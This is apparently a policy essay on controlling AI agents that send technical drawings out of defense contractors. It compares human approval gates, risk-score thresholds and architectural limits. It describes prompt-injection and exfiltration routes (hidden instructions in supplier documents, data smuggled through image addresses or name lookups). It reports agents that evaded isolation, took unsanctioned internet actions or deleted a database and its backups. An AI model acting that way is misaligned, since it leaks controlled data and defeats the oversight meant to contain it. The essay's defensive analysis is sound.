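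Finally, the approval gate records the decision. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't show which version of the file she saw. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, calls for a signed receipt listing the action and its inputs, the person the agent was working for, the agent's identity, the approver, the decision, the time and the outcome. An investigator could use it months later to establish who released a drawing and to whom.

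The evidence for the design in *Guarded Commits* is modest. Its validator correctly sorted 999 artificial workflows into those with a proper approval step and those without, and replaying old records reproduced the recorded file hashes. Nobody has compared the design with an approval system in daily use. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that a valid record shows an approval covers the action but cannot show that the reviewer was right.

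### The drawing package at the gate

In the drawing example, the agent compresses twelve drawings and requests the upload. The gate holds the package, computes its hash and shows the approver the twelve files and the name of the machine shop.

Some versions of the disclosure now fail. If a hidden instruction makes the agent add the sensor folder after approval, the hash no longer matches and the upload stops. If the agent adds the folder before approval, the approver sees a few dozen extra files in the bracket package. If the portal rejects the package and the agent tries a public file-sharing site instead, the approval no longer applies because the recipient has changed.

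The original version is harder, because an approver who checks only names and markings will let the twelfth drawing through. One who opens the file and knows the pod might recognize the sensor's mounting points, and could then approve the other eleven drawings without it. The engineer who requested the package is the obvious approver, but she may be the wrong choice because she knows brackets and already believes the folder is fine. Someone from the sensor team would do better. The gate could help by displaying the drawing's lineage, if anyone recorded it.

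### Blame and the junior reviewer

Critics object that approval mostly gives the company somebody to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift. The book calls this reviewer a "moral crumple zone," the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it. According to the book, European and Indian data protection law keeps the organization accountable whatever the reviewer decides. No court has yet divided responsibility between the organization behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's actions.

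Those laws concern personal data, but a defense contractor is in a similar position because the company signs the contract and makes the compliance claims. A junior reviewer can't take over the company's liability, though she can still lose her job.

How people perceive responsibility also gives companies little excuse. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, while an AI system limited each participant to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants' judgments of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options, even when there was only one. Faas and colleagues conclude that oversight should give people the knowledge and actual influence that responsibility requires. That is sensible for approving files too, although the task differs from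 supervising a drone.

The objection is right about a badly designed approval process. Export law already has a better model in the empowered official. A contractor could give its approvers the same protection from reprisal, enough time to open the files, and a manager who is accountable for their workload. That costs money, and people with the authority to refuse a transfer and the knowledge to spot a traced sensor are too scarce to spend all day approving files.

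### What counts as "every" transfer

Read literally, the rule would require at least thirteen approvals for the drawing package, one for each of the twelve copies to the staging folder and one for the upload. The compressed file might require a fourteenth. Larger tasks involve hundreds of copies, and people don't put up with hundreds of prompts. In 80 of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, users had switched to a mode that allows every action without a prompt.

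The sensible fix is to require approval only when a transfer gives someone new access to the data or takes it out of the contractor's control. The twelve copies to staging would then need no approval if the same people can open both folders. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific work with agents, makes a similar distinction. Its agents can edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, where a changed file could alter their own permissions. They also need confirmation each time they submit a job.

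This repair leaves software to decide which copies are harmless, for instance by comparing who can open each folder, and it will be wrong about a folder that quietly synchronizes with a partner company. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which some rules block actions outright, others let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. A supporter of human approval can accept this if "low-risk" means that nobody new can read the data. If it means more than that, the position starts to become the case for preset limits.

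Approvers can also decide on several files at once. European payment rules allow one authentication for a batch of payments if it is specific to the total amount and the payees, although a batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. Twelve drawings for one machine shop make a manageable batch, but four thousand files for thirty suppliers are too many for an approver to review properly before approving them.

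Approving a plan in advance is less useful here. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision on an abstract plan. In the drawing example, the plan would be to collect the bracket drawings and send them to the shop. Any approver would agree to that plan, and the agent would still send out the sensor drawing.

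Reusing past approvals avoids few human reviews if each new request must exactly match an earlier one. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on records of 33,056 code reviews, exact matches would have avoided 0.9% of them. Adding a rule that automatically approved documentation-only changes raised the figure to 8.5%, and the results rarely differed from the recorded human decisions. A similar rule for translations produced a different outcome from the human reviewer's in roughly 63% of the cases it added. Engineering drawings go through revisions, so a contractor would probably see few exact matches as well.

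Most of the approver's work would therefore come from new outgoing packages. A company that sends ten a week can have a knowledgeable person open every file. One that sends several hundred a day would need a staff of such people, or it would end up with the 96-second reviewer.

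## The case for letting agents transfer data within set limits

A contractor can avoid the problem of the 96-second reviewer by sending her fewer requests. The agent makes routine, reversible transfers by itself, and software holds the rare, irreversible ones for a person to review. Supporters argue that a knowledgeable reviewer's attention is scarce, and that a company wastes it on twelve copies to a staging folder when she could be reviewing the upload. They can make this argument without claiming that agents are trustworthy.

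Companies already move a lot of data under rules set in advance. Nobody approves each file in a nightly backup, and a portal rule that a manager approved once can satisfy NIST SP 800-171 for years. Unlike a backup script, an agent chooses what to move, but the contractor can still decide in advance what it may choose.

Slow approval also creates a security risk. An engineer who waits all afternoon for permission to make a harmless copy may send the file herself by some route that leaves no log.

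Contractors may also lack the staff to approve every transfer. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubts that agencies can keep a person at every step and would rely on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools, MeriTalk reports. He was talking about agencies and gave no staffing figures, but a five-person machine shop is unlikely to have more people to spare. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* goes further and calls the human reviewer a "systemic vulnerability" when an agent processes thousands of data points per second. That may be true of data points, but no contractor sends out drawing packages at that rate.

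### The Leidos proposal

Leidos, a defense contractor with about 50,000 employees, published a scheme of this kind on October 27, 2026, in a promotional article that ACCESS Newswire (2026) distributed. The unnamed writer recalls building an agent to route expense approvals. The agent misapplied a rule and nearly approved a misfiled purchase.

Under the scheme, the contractor keeps a register that lists who built each agent, what it may access and how much autonomy it has earned. Before each action, software scores how familiar the task is, how safe the outcome would be and how easily the action could be reversed, then compares the result with a threshold. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, while a person must approve those that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse. Every decision, human or machine, is recorded in a log whose entries are linked by hashes so that later tampering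 can be detected.

Leidos calls this approach human-on-the-loop governance, in which monitoring is continuous and people step in only for actions that warrant it. When a person must approve every decision, Leidos says, the approval queue becomes a bottleneck. The two approaches differ less than their names suggest, because a person still decides on any action the software escalates.

Leidos sells such systems. Two weeks after the article, it launched a product whose agents investigate security alerts, with each customer deciding when the AI may act and when it may only recommend an action (Leidos, 2026). This commercial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the article gives no test results, no threshold and none of the weights, which matter a great deal.

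Suppose the software scores the upload of the bracket drawings from 0 to 1, with 1.0 for familiarity, 0.8 for outcome safety and 0.1 for reversibility (all invented figures). The average is 0.63, which passes a threshold of 0.6 because the agent's long experience offsets the fact that nobody can take the files back. If the software uses the lowest score instead, the upload gets 0.1 and waits for human approval.

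The database company MongoDB describes a formula better suited to this, in which an action's score is confidence × (1 − business risk). The agent acts alone on a high score, defers to a person on a middle one and halts on a low one. Since confidence can't exceed 1, an action with a risk of 0.7 can't score above 0.3. If a contractor requires a score of 0.5 for independent action, the agent will halt or defer to a person on every action rated at 0.7 risk, however confident it is.

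Monitoring is a weaker safeguard for data transfers than for most other actions. An upload takes seconds, so a person monitoring the agent will usually notice only after the recipient has the files, and she may not be watching at all. Ackerson (2026), in *The 5 Pillars of Calibrated Trust*, argues that designers should assume people will eventually stop paying attention and should build containment into the system. *Operationalizing Calibrated Trust* (GovConWire, 2025), which lists Ackerson as a principal engineer at Leidos, likewise concedes that architectural limits must underlie any human oversight. This proposal therefore depends partly on the third position, that system design should decide what can leave.

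### What speed is worth

Most of the published evidence on speed consists of claims by officials and vendors, and little of it clearly involves transfers.

Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. The report has no details about the workflow, how it was timed or whether the agent moved any data. Even if the agent did move data, requiring human approval would not necessarily eliminate the time saved. If an approver was always available, twenty approvals of 15 minutes each would bring the job to 20 hours, still a saving of 80%.

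On short tasks, waiting for approval cancels a larger share of the time an agent saves. Hetrick's team also built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force, and he said the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A 15-minute wait would use up most of that saving. Of the two agents, this one is more likely to need permission to transfer data, because an incident report is only useful once somebody receives it. However, an official could read the draft and send it herself.

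Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, shows that demand is high. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026) reported in June that more than 1.6 million personnel had used the platform and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in six months. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September a senior official put the number of users at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom use generative AI nearly every day. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher weekly figure from a top defense official. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total number of users, so at least one figure is imprecise or out of date.

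These counts measure use, not benefit. CDAO also claims that people have cut many tasks "from months to days", and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, spoke of a two-week task cut to three hours, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*. Neither claim comes with timing data. Google Cloud's examples for its agent-building tool on the platform are drafting meeting papers and award submissions, and breaking projects into checklists. Agents doing these tasks need to read files and perhaps write a draft, but not to send anything.

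Much of the gain in security work also comes from reading data. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes tools that let analysts query huge stores of network data in ordinary language, but gives no figures. In March, Leidos (2026) announced an investment in Dropzone AI, whose chief executive claims its agents let security teams respond up to 90% faster. Those agents mostly review alerts and gather context, and take further action only if authorized.

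### Cyber defense in seconds

Cyber defense is the best argument for letting agents act without approval. If an intruder is copying a contractor's technical drawings at night, an agent that has to wake someone for approval may act too late. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, said that the Army responds to threats "at the human speed" and needs to do so "at the machine speed", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*.

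The Army's Project Griffin is a pilot for agents that respond to attacks on its networks. The software is to carry out a rapid automated response when suspicious behavior meets "specified thresholds", according to wording reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds. The Army also wants a kill switch that stops pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

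The project is too new to have shown that autonomous response works. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said an existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Without the false alarm rate, that figure is not enough to decide whether an agent should act on a detection, because a false alarm could disconnect a working factory.

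Even if Griffin succeeds, it will support only part of the case for autonomous transfers. Blocking a connection or isolating a computer removes access that an administrator can restore. A contractor could let an agent do both within seconds and still require a person to approve every outgoing file. The undo function can reverse a firewall block but can't retrieve a drawing that has been sent, and a kill switch for pending actions can't reverse a finished upload.

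The exception is an agent that has to move data to protect it, for instance from a compromised server to a clean one. That seems acceptable if the contractor chose the destination beforehand and it is inside the enclave. If the agent can pick the destination, an attacker who steers it could have it send the drawings to the attacker's own server. Sok himself raised the general worry that if adversaries attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed".

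Contractors also complain that the government has set no rules for this. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) calls on the government to define who may authorize an automated defensive response, who is liable for its unintended effects, and what doctrine applies when AI systems fight each other. The paper is based on a presentation by the chief information security officer of Leidos, who chairs the alliance's board, so it isn't independent support for the Leidos proposal.

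The complaint about missing rules is strongest for actions that reach beyond the contractor's own network. A company has little need for a doctrine to disconnect its own laptop. But if its agent cuts off a supplier or a system the military is using, it would help to know in advance who pays for the damage. The missing rules are a reason to keep automated defense inside the company's network for now, but they have little bearing on whether an agent may send drawings to a machine shop.

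### Sorting the five kinds of transfer

A threshold scheme would probably sort transfers as follows, though a contractor could choose weights that gave different results.

| Transfer | Can the contractor undo it? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Copy within the enclave | Usually | Runs alone if the same people can open both folders |
| Code commit | With effort, in an internal repository | Runs alone internally; waits if the repository is public |
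| Files to an approved subcontractor | Only with the subcontractor's help | Depends on the weights |
| Upload to an outside service | No | Waits, or the software refuses it |
| Move between classification levels | Not once restricted data has moved down | Downward moves wait, except through an approved guard |

Four of the five rows are close to what a sensible supporter of human approval would accept, provided that person doesn't insist on a prompt for every internal copy. The disagreement is mainly about the remaining row, which covers files for approved subcontractors. These transfers are familiar and the recipient is known, which raises the score, but they are hard to reverse, which lowers it. They are also the transfers a busy contractor would most like to automate.

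Under the Leidos article's wording, actions pause when they are both high-consequence and hard to reverse. This doesn't settle the matter, because a bracket drawing for a regular supplier can look low-consequence even when it isn't.

### The drawing package under a threshold

In the drawing example, the agent makes its twelve copies without asking, which is fine. It then requests the upload to a shop it has sent packages to many times from this folder. The portal is the approved one, and every file has the expected marking. The upload passes on the averaged scores above, and the sensor data reaches the shop a few seconds later. The person monitoring sees a normal entry in the log.

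The scheme does better against some other versions. If the agent tries a public file-sharing site after the portal rejects the package, the unfamiliar destination lowers the score and the software holds the upload. A hidden instruction that adds the sensor folder might also lower the score and trigger a hold, if the software checks where the files came from as well as where they are going.

A contractor could improve the original case by scoring each file as well as the task. The agent has often sent packages to this shop, but perhaps nobody has ever sent the shop the twelfth drawing. A person could approve the first release of a file to a given recipient, and the agent could then resend the same file without approval. But engineering work constantly produces new revisions, so many transfers would still need approval.

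A less burdensome option is a delay. The portal could hold each package for an hour before the shop can open it, and anyone at the contractor could cancel the upload during that time. This helps only if somebody checks the package, and nothing about it gives anyone a reason to.

Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that a hurried human approver would also have let the twelfth drawing through. The scheme only needs to catch more of these files than human approvers do in practice, and testing that requires measuring how often approvers catch them.

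### Who sets the threshold

Leidos leaves the choice to the customer. Giving the contractor that authority is reasonable because it is responsible for its data, but it may be behind on deliveries when it decides. A manager who lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 gets faster shipments immediately and may not learn the consequences for years. A small supplier would probably keep the vendor's default setting.

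Army Cyber Command, which is training agents for its own work on networks, has a more demanding process. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in August that a group meets daily to set the agents' guardrails and decide which risks a human should answer for, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Few contractors could spare the people for that, but they could at least require someone outside the delivery team to approve any change to the threshold, and log each change as carefully as a transfer.

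The source of the scores also matters. If the agent's own model rates how safe its action is, a hidden instruction that corrupts the action can corrupt the rating too. MongoDB's framework warns against relying on a language model's internal probabilities alone as a measure of confidence. A contractor can at least score reversibility without a model, using a fixed table that gives every public upload the lowest score.

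### How an agent earns more autonomy

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a system that gives each agent a trust score of up to 100. Between 41 and 70, an agent may write data, with a person approving high-risk operations. Between 71 and 90, it may execute and modify, and the software flags anomalies for review. Above 90, it has full access and people only audit it afterward. To move up, an agent must keep its score above the threshold throughout a rolling period, and it moves down immediately if its safety score falls too low or the software detects an injection.

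Quick demotion is sensible, but the score reflects only errors that somebody notices. Nobody notices the sensor drawing, so that upload would count as a success and bring the agent closer to promotion.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. When a run of transfers has no failures, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of transfers. After 300 clean transfers, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a contractor would need about 30,000 clean transfers, all properly checked. The count should arguably restart whenever the provider updates the model.

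An agent should earn autonomy separately for each kind of transfer, because a thousand good copies inside the enclave, though decent evidence about the next copy, are poor evidence about a public upload. The top AWS tier, which gives an agent full access with only an audit afterward, would be a bad fit for transfers a contractor can't undo.

Army Cyber Command is running the closest thing to a real trial of earned autonomy. It trains agents in a sandbox, treats each one like a new human operator and plans to loosen the guardrails gradually. Eubank said that none had strayed so far. But the agents have built this record under supervision. Eubank also said in October that "all work right now" still has a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

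### When small transfers add up

A scheme that scores each transfer separately can approve data split into forty small packages when it would have held the same data sent as one large package. MongoDB's framework has a "high-watermark principle" for compound tasks, which usually means that the riskiest step sets the rating for the whole task. This keeps an upload from passing as part of a long series of harmless copies. It doesn't catch the forty packages, because each of them is rated low and so the whole task is too.

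It would help if the software kept a running total of what all the contractor's agents together had sent each recipient over a month, and held any package that would take the total over a limit. The limit would have to apply to each recipient, since a separate allowance for each agent would let five agents send five times as much.

Limits on quantity don't help when the danger comes from combining data. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at the same November conference where Hetrick spoke. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans could work out which units were most vulnerable, even if no single document contained that assessment. The Internet Security Alliance also lists the risk that AI can combine unclassified information into something sensitive or even classified.

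In the drawing example, ten packages that are each harmless might together reveal the sensor's size and weight, even if none includes a drawing of it. A person approving one package at a time would miss this too, unless the gate showed her everything the shop already had and she knew enough about the pod to work out what it all revealed.

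## The case for limiting what agents can reach

An agent cannot send a drawing to a server it has no connection to, even if it follows a hidden instruction and a tired reviewer approves the transfer. An approval gate fails when a reviewer misjudges a transfer, and a threshold fails when the score is wrong. People who favor limiting an agent's reach want a main safeguard that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment or the score.

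MeriTalk reports that Gary Barlet, public sector chief technology officer at the security company Illumio, told a conference on December 2, "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails." In the ASIS International article that calls human reviewers a vulnerability, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defense industry, argues that reviewers tend to assume the machine is right and end up rubber-stamping its work. He thinks a company's security strategy has already failed if it depends on somebody spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line agent log. That is probably true, but reading such a log is much harder than opening twelve drawings, and he gives no measurements for either task.

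Illumio sells software that blocks unwanted network connections. The other executives quoted below work for Appgate, GDIT and Fortinet, which also sell security products or services. GDIT hosted the December event.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST, which has no products to sell, runs the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems and publishes the designs. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on identities and permissions for agents inside organizations in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper consists largely of questions, and some raise difficulties for anyone who wants tight limits, including how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined.

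The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it with an August post about bad habits in early deployments and, on October 27, with ten design tenets. Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also keep the rules on what an agent may do separate from its own decisions about what to try, and involve people when the stakes are higher.

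NIST clearly favors limits outside the model, but it has yet to demonstrate them for agents. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its practice guide is still to come. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) David Soto, security chief at the company Trellix, described the government's current efforts as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

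### A separate identity for each agent

People often let an agent use their own login because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, criticizes this habit. Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer at Appgate, wants each agent to have its "own specific governed identity" instead.

SPIFFE is one framework for limiting what agents can reach. When an agent starts, a service checks which program is running and issues it a cryptographic identity. The agent presents that identity whenever it opens a file, along with proof of which engineer it is working for, and a well-configured file server grants access only to files that both the agent and the engineer may open. If the engineer may open forty folders and the agent three, and only two folders are on both lists, the agent can open only those two. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which an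 engineer without access to sensor data obtains it through an agent that has access.

A separate identity helps only if it comes with few permissions. IT Brew describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If the agent's account had not been allowed to delete backups, the company could probably have recovered the database.

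### Credentials that expire

An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to use a service. Anyone who has the key can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries a key from tool to tool gives outsiders many chances to copy it.

John Sahlin, a vice president at GDIT, advocates "zero persistent anything", meaning that an agent gets temporary, conditional permissions for a specific task and no standing access. In the drawing example, the engineer's request could produce a token, a signed digital pass that expires after thirty minutes. It would let the agent read the bracket folder and upload one package to the machine shop's account. A thief who found the token in a log the next day could not use it. The contractor can also bind the token to a private key that never leaves the agent's machine, so that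 a copied token fails even before it expires. If a subcontractor's approval lapses at noon, the agent loses access by 12:30, provided the server checks the approval before issuing a new token.

Token expiry does little to prevent misuse during a task, since an upload takes seconds. An attacker who steals the key used to sign tokens can also forge new ones. Foreign actors once used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026).

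### Connections blocked unless listed

Many office networks let a computer contact any address that isn't on a list of bad ones. Barlet recommends that networks instead block an agent's connections by default and permit only those to specific data sources. A firewall around the machine that runs the agent holds the list of permitted sources and drops all other traffic.

Limiting what an agent can reach is probably the most useful of the designs for preventing leaks. The agent can't upload an oversized file to a public sharing site, or send out a drawing's dimensions by writing them into the address of an image it loads from an attacker's server, even if nobody foresaw either trick. The contractor still has to restrict the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. An agent can write data into the name it looks up, and the lookup may carry that data to whoever runs the name's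 server, even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows.

A recent test shows why it isn't enough to tell an agent where it may go. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public project. The test environment already let them reach more than they were supposed to use, so they didn't have to break out of it.

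An agent cut off from the internet can still have many places to send data. ExecutiveGov reports that about 600 organizations connect to JWICS, the Top Secret network. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued in August that agencies need clearly defined limits on autonomous systems on JWICS, or the effects of one system's actions could spread across every connected network.

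### A gateway outside the model

A firewall list that permits the portal permits any file to go to any account on it. A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its permitted destinations and opens each request. It can check which account will receive the package, inspect the files and refuse the upload. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal recommended using a gateway to monitor what goes into and out of the model and to interrupt access when necessary, MeriTalk reports.

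The gateway has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so it has access to the unencrypted contents of every drawing. It therefore belongs inside the enclave, and it is an attractive target for intruders. Like an approval gate, the gateway should be the only software that holds the portal password. Recognizing forbidden content is harder, because it depends on tracking what each file contains.

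The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a similar arrangement in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices published on October 16, 2026. They advise operators to limit agents to a strict list of permitted connections and to route any access the agents need through a monitored gateway. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies think it may also apply to those that deploy them.

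The main technical weakness of relying on system design is that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which the agencies also tell operators to expect, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In an OpenAI evaluation that Bhushan contrasts with the British tests, models got around their isolation controls and reached other companies' systems. An agent that packages drawings has much less reason to attack a firewall than one taking a hacking test, but NIST warns in its August post that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a flaw or pick up a forgotten credential to get more access. The claim that an agent has no route therefore depends on how the system is configured, and somebody has to keep testing that configuration. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies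 want operators to attack their own controls before deployment and, after an incident, to check the connection lists, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that sends

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data whenever it reads text from an outsider. Removing any one of them prevents the attack, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

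Fernandez suggested dividing a workflow among several agents and giving each only the privileges it needs. In the drawing example, a reading agent could search the bracket folder and copy files to staging, but would have no outside connection. A sending agent could upload from staging to the shop's account but couldn't open the drawing store. A hidden instruction in a supplier's quotation would then reach only the reading agent, which can't send anything out.

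If the reading agent passes free text to the sending agent, that text can include the hidden instruction. Limiting the message to a list of files and a recipient chosen from a menu is safer. The sender then hardly needs to be a language model, since a short script can upload a folder and can't follow instructions in a document.

The reader agent can still put the wrong file in staging, either by mistake or because an instruction steered it. The separation keeps that file from reaching strangers, but the machine shop could still receive it.

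### Shutting an agent down

Pillai named three gaps in current deployments: missing identities, poor visibility, and no way to quickly disable a compromised agent. Fernandez wants the employees responsible for an agent to have a kill switch.

To shut down an agent, the contractor has to stop the program, cancel queued uploads, stop any other agents it started, and revoke its credentials. Some servers accept any token with a valid signature without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. If tokens last five minutes instead of thirty, the agent could keep its access for up to five minutes after the shutdown rather than thirty. If the agent uses an engineer's login, revoking it also locks the engineer out, so people may hesitate to do it.

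Pillai thinks a person who has to investigate an alert first may be too slow to prevent data theft. Appgate is developing an automatic switch that would quarantine an agent when its behavior departs from normal. He would allow human oversight for mission-critical systems, so that a false positive doesn't trigger a shutdown. A false alarm on outgoing drawings would do little more than delay a package, so automatic shutdown seems worthwhile there. The switch would not have caught the twelfth drawing, because the agent behaved normally.

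### What a log has to record

Booth and colleagues want logs to link each action to the agent that took it and back to a human authorization, and they want organizations to track the prompts and data that went into the agent's decisions. For the drawing package, that would mean something like this:

| What to record | Entry for the drawing package |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its name, its software and model versions, and a task number |
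| Requester | The engineer, with the text of her request |
| Authority | The portal rule and its version, and the manager who approved it |
| Data | The name, source folder and hash of each of the twelve files |
| Destination | The shop's account, as well as the portal's address |
| Result | The time, the size and whether the upload succeeded |

Contractors most easily overlook the rule's version and the files' hashes. If a manager changes a rule in June, an investigator in November needs to know what it allowed in May. A file name is little evidence of the file's contents, since anybody can save a different drawing under the same name.

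The gateway or the file server should write the log entries, because an agent that can edit its own log can delete the record of its mistakes. Tidwell wants companies to store the agent's reasoning too, in an "immutable black box" like a flight recorder. In his example, a maintenance agent recommends changing a part's tolerance, and the stored reasoning should show whether the agent relied on verified physics data or on an unverified supplier update.

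A model's written reasons could help an investigator, but they aren't necessarily what produced its choice, and a hidden instruction can shape them along with the rest of the model's output. An investigator should check them against the gateway's records.

A disclosure can go unnoticed for months, so the contractor should keep its logs at least that long. But logs that contain full requests and file contents also contain controlled unclassified information, so the contractor has to protect them like the drawings for as long as it keeps them. There is little official advice on such choices yet. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and could update its general guidance as a result, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

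### How hash-chaining exposes a changed record

Leidos proposes a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and NIST's tenets call for a tamper-evident trail. Each entry in such a log includes the hash of the entry before it. If *r*ₙ is the text of record number *n*, and H is the function that computes hashes, then

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ joined to *h*ₙ₋₁).

Every hash therefore depends on all the records up to that point. Suppose somebody edits record 600 of 1,000 to replace the twelfth drawing's name with that of an ordinary bracket. The hash of record 600 changes and no longer matches the copy in record 601. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

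The editor can hide the break by recomputing every hash from 600 to 1,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. So the chain alone offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole log. To detect such a rewrite, the contractor regularly copies the latest hash to a place that person can't alter, such as a server run by another company. A rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the copy. Comparing the two also reveals whether someone has deleted the last fifty records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. If the contractor copies the hash every hour, an editor can change only the past hour's records without being detected.

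Hash-chaining detects a change but can't restore the original record, so the contractor needs a second copy of the log. It also can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

### What a log can do after a disclosure

Suppose a sensor engineer visits the machine shop and recognizes her mounting points on a drawing. The contractor can search its log for the drawing's hash and find every upload that included it. If two other shops also received it, the contractor can ask all three to delete the file, tell the Pentagon exactly what went where, and correct the rule before the next package goes out. Without the log, it might have to assume that every supplier had received everything in the folder.

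The search matches hashes, so it finds only identical files. If somebody re-saved the drawing in another format, the contractor would need the file's lineage to find that copy. By the spring, the shop's machinists have also had months to look at the sensor data. The contractor can use the log to keep a fourth shop from receiving the data, but anyone who has already seen it may still remember it.

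### Decoy files

A decoy file is a fake that nobody has a reason to open, so opening it raises an alarm. Tidwell proposes putting fake design specifications with unique digital fingerprints into engineering databases. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's email leads an agent to open or export one, the security team gets a silent alert, ideally before any real data leaves. He would also create folders for fake high-priority projects that employees can't see but an agent scanning the network can find. The federal practices also include decoys, placed to reveal agents that have gained access beyond their intended bounds.

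Even if Tidwell is right that no legitimate task requires contact with the fake folders, an agent asked to find every drawing of a bracket may search widely and open a decoy innocently. If the decoy is in a folder that the agent has no permission to open, an alarm means the permissions have failed, and the contractor should stop the agent immediately. A decoy in a folder the agent is allowed to open will produce more false alarms.

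Decoys have to look real, so a fake specification that ends up in a genuine package could lead a shop to make a useless or dangerous part. The gateway should therefore have a list of the decoys' fingerprints and block any file that matches. Tidwell reports no trial of the method, and it would not help with the twelfth drawing, because the agent found that drawing where it was supposed to look.

### How much use is left

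Critics can fairly object that an agent restricted to one folder and one recipient isn't much better than a script. People use agents because they can deal with the unexpected. If a bracket drawing refers to a part whose file is in another folder, an unrestricted agent fetches the file, while a restricted one stops and asks.

SpruceID, a company that commented on NIST's project, proposes that an agent needing more access should send a request to a human approver or another authorized agent. The request should be clear on its own so that someone can review it later. This is sensible, but it brings back approval prompts, and NIST warns in the August post that people who get too many access requests learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Temporary exceptions can also become permanent if nobody removes them, and after a year the agent may have nearly as much access as the engineer.

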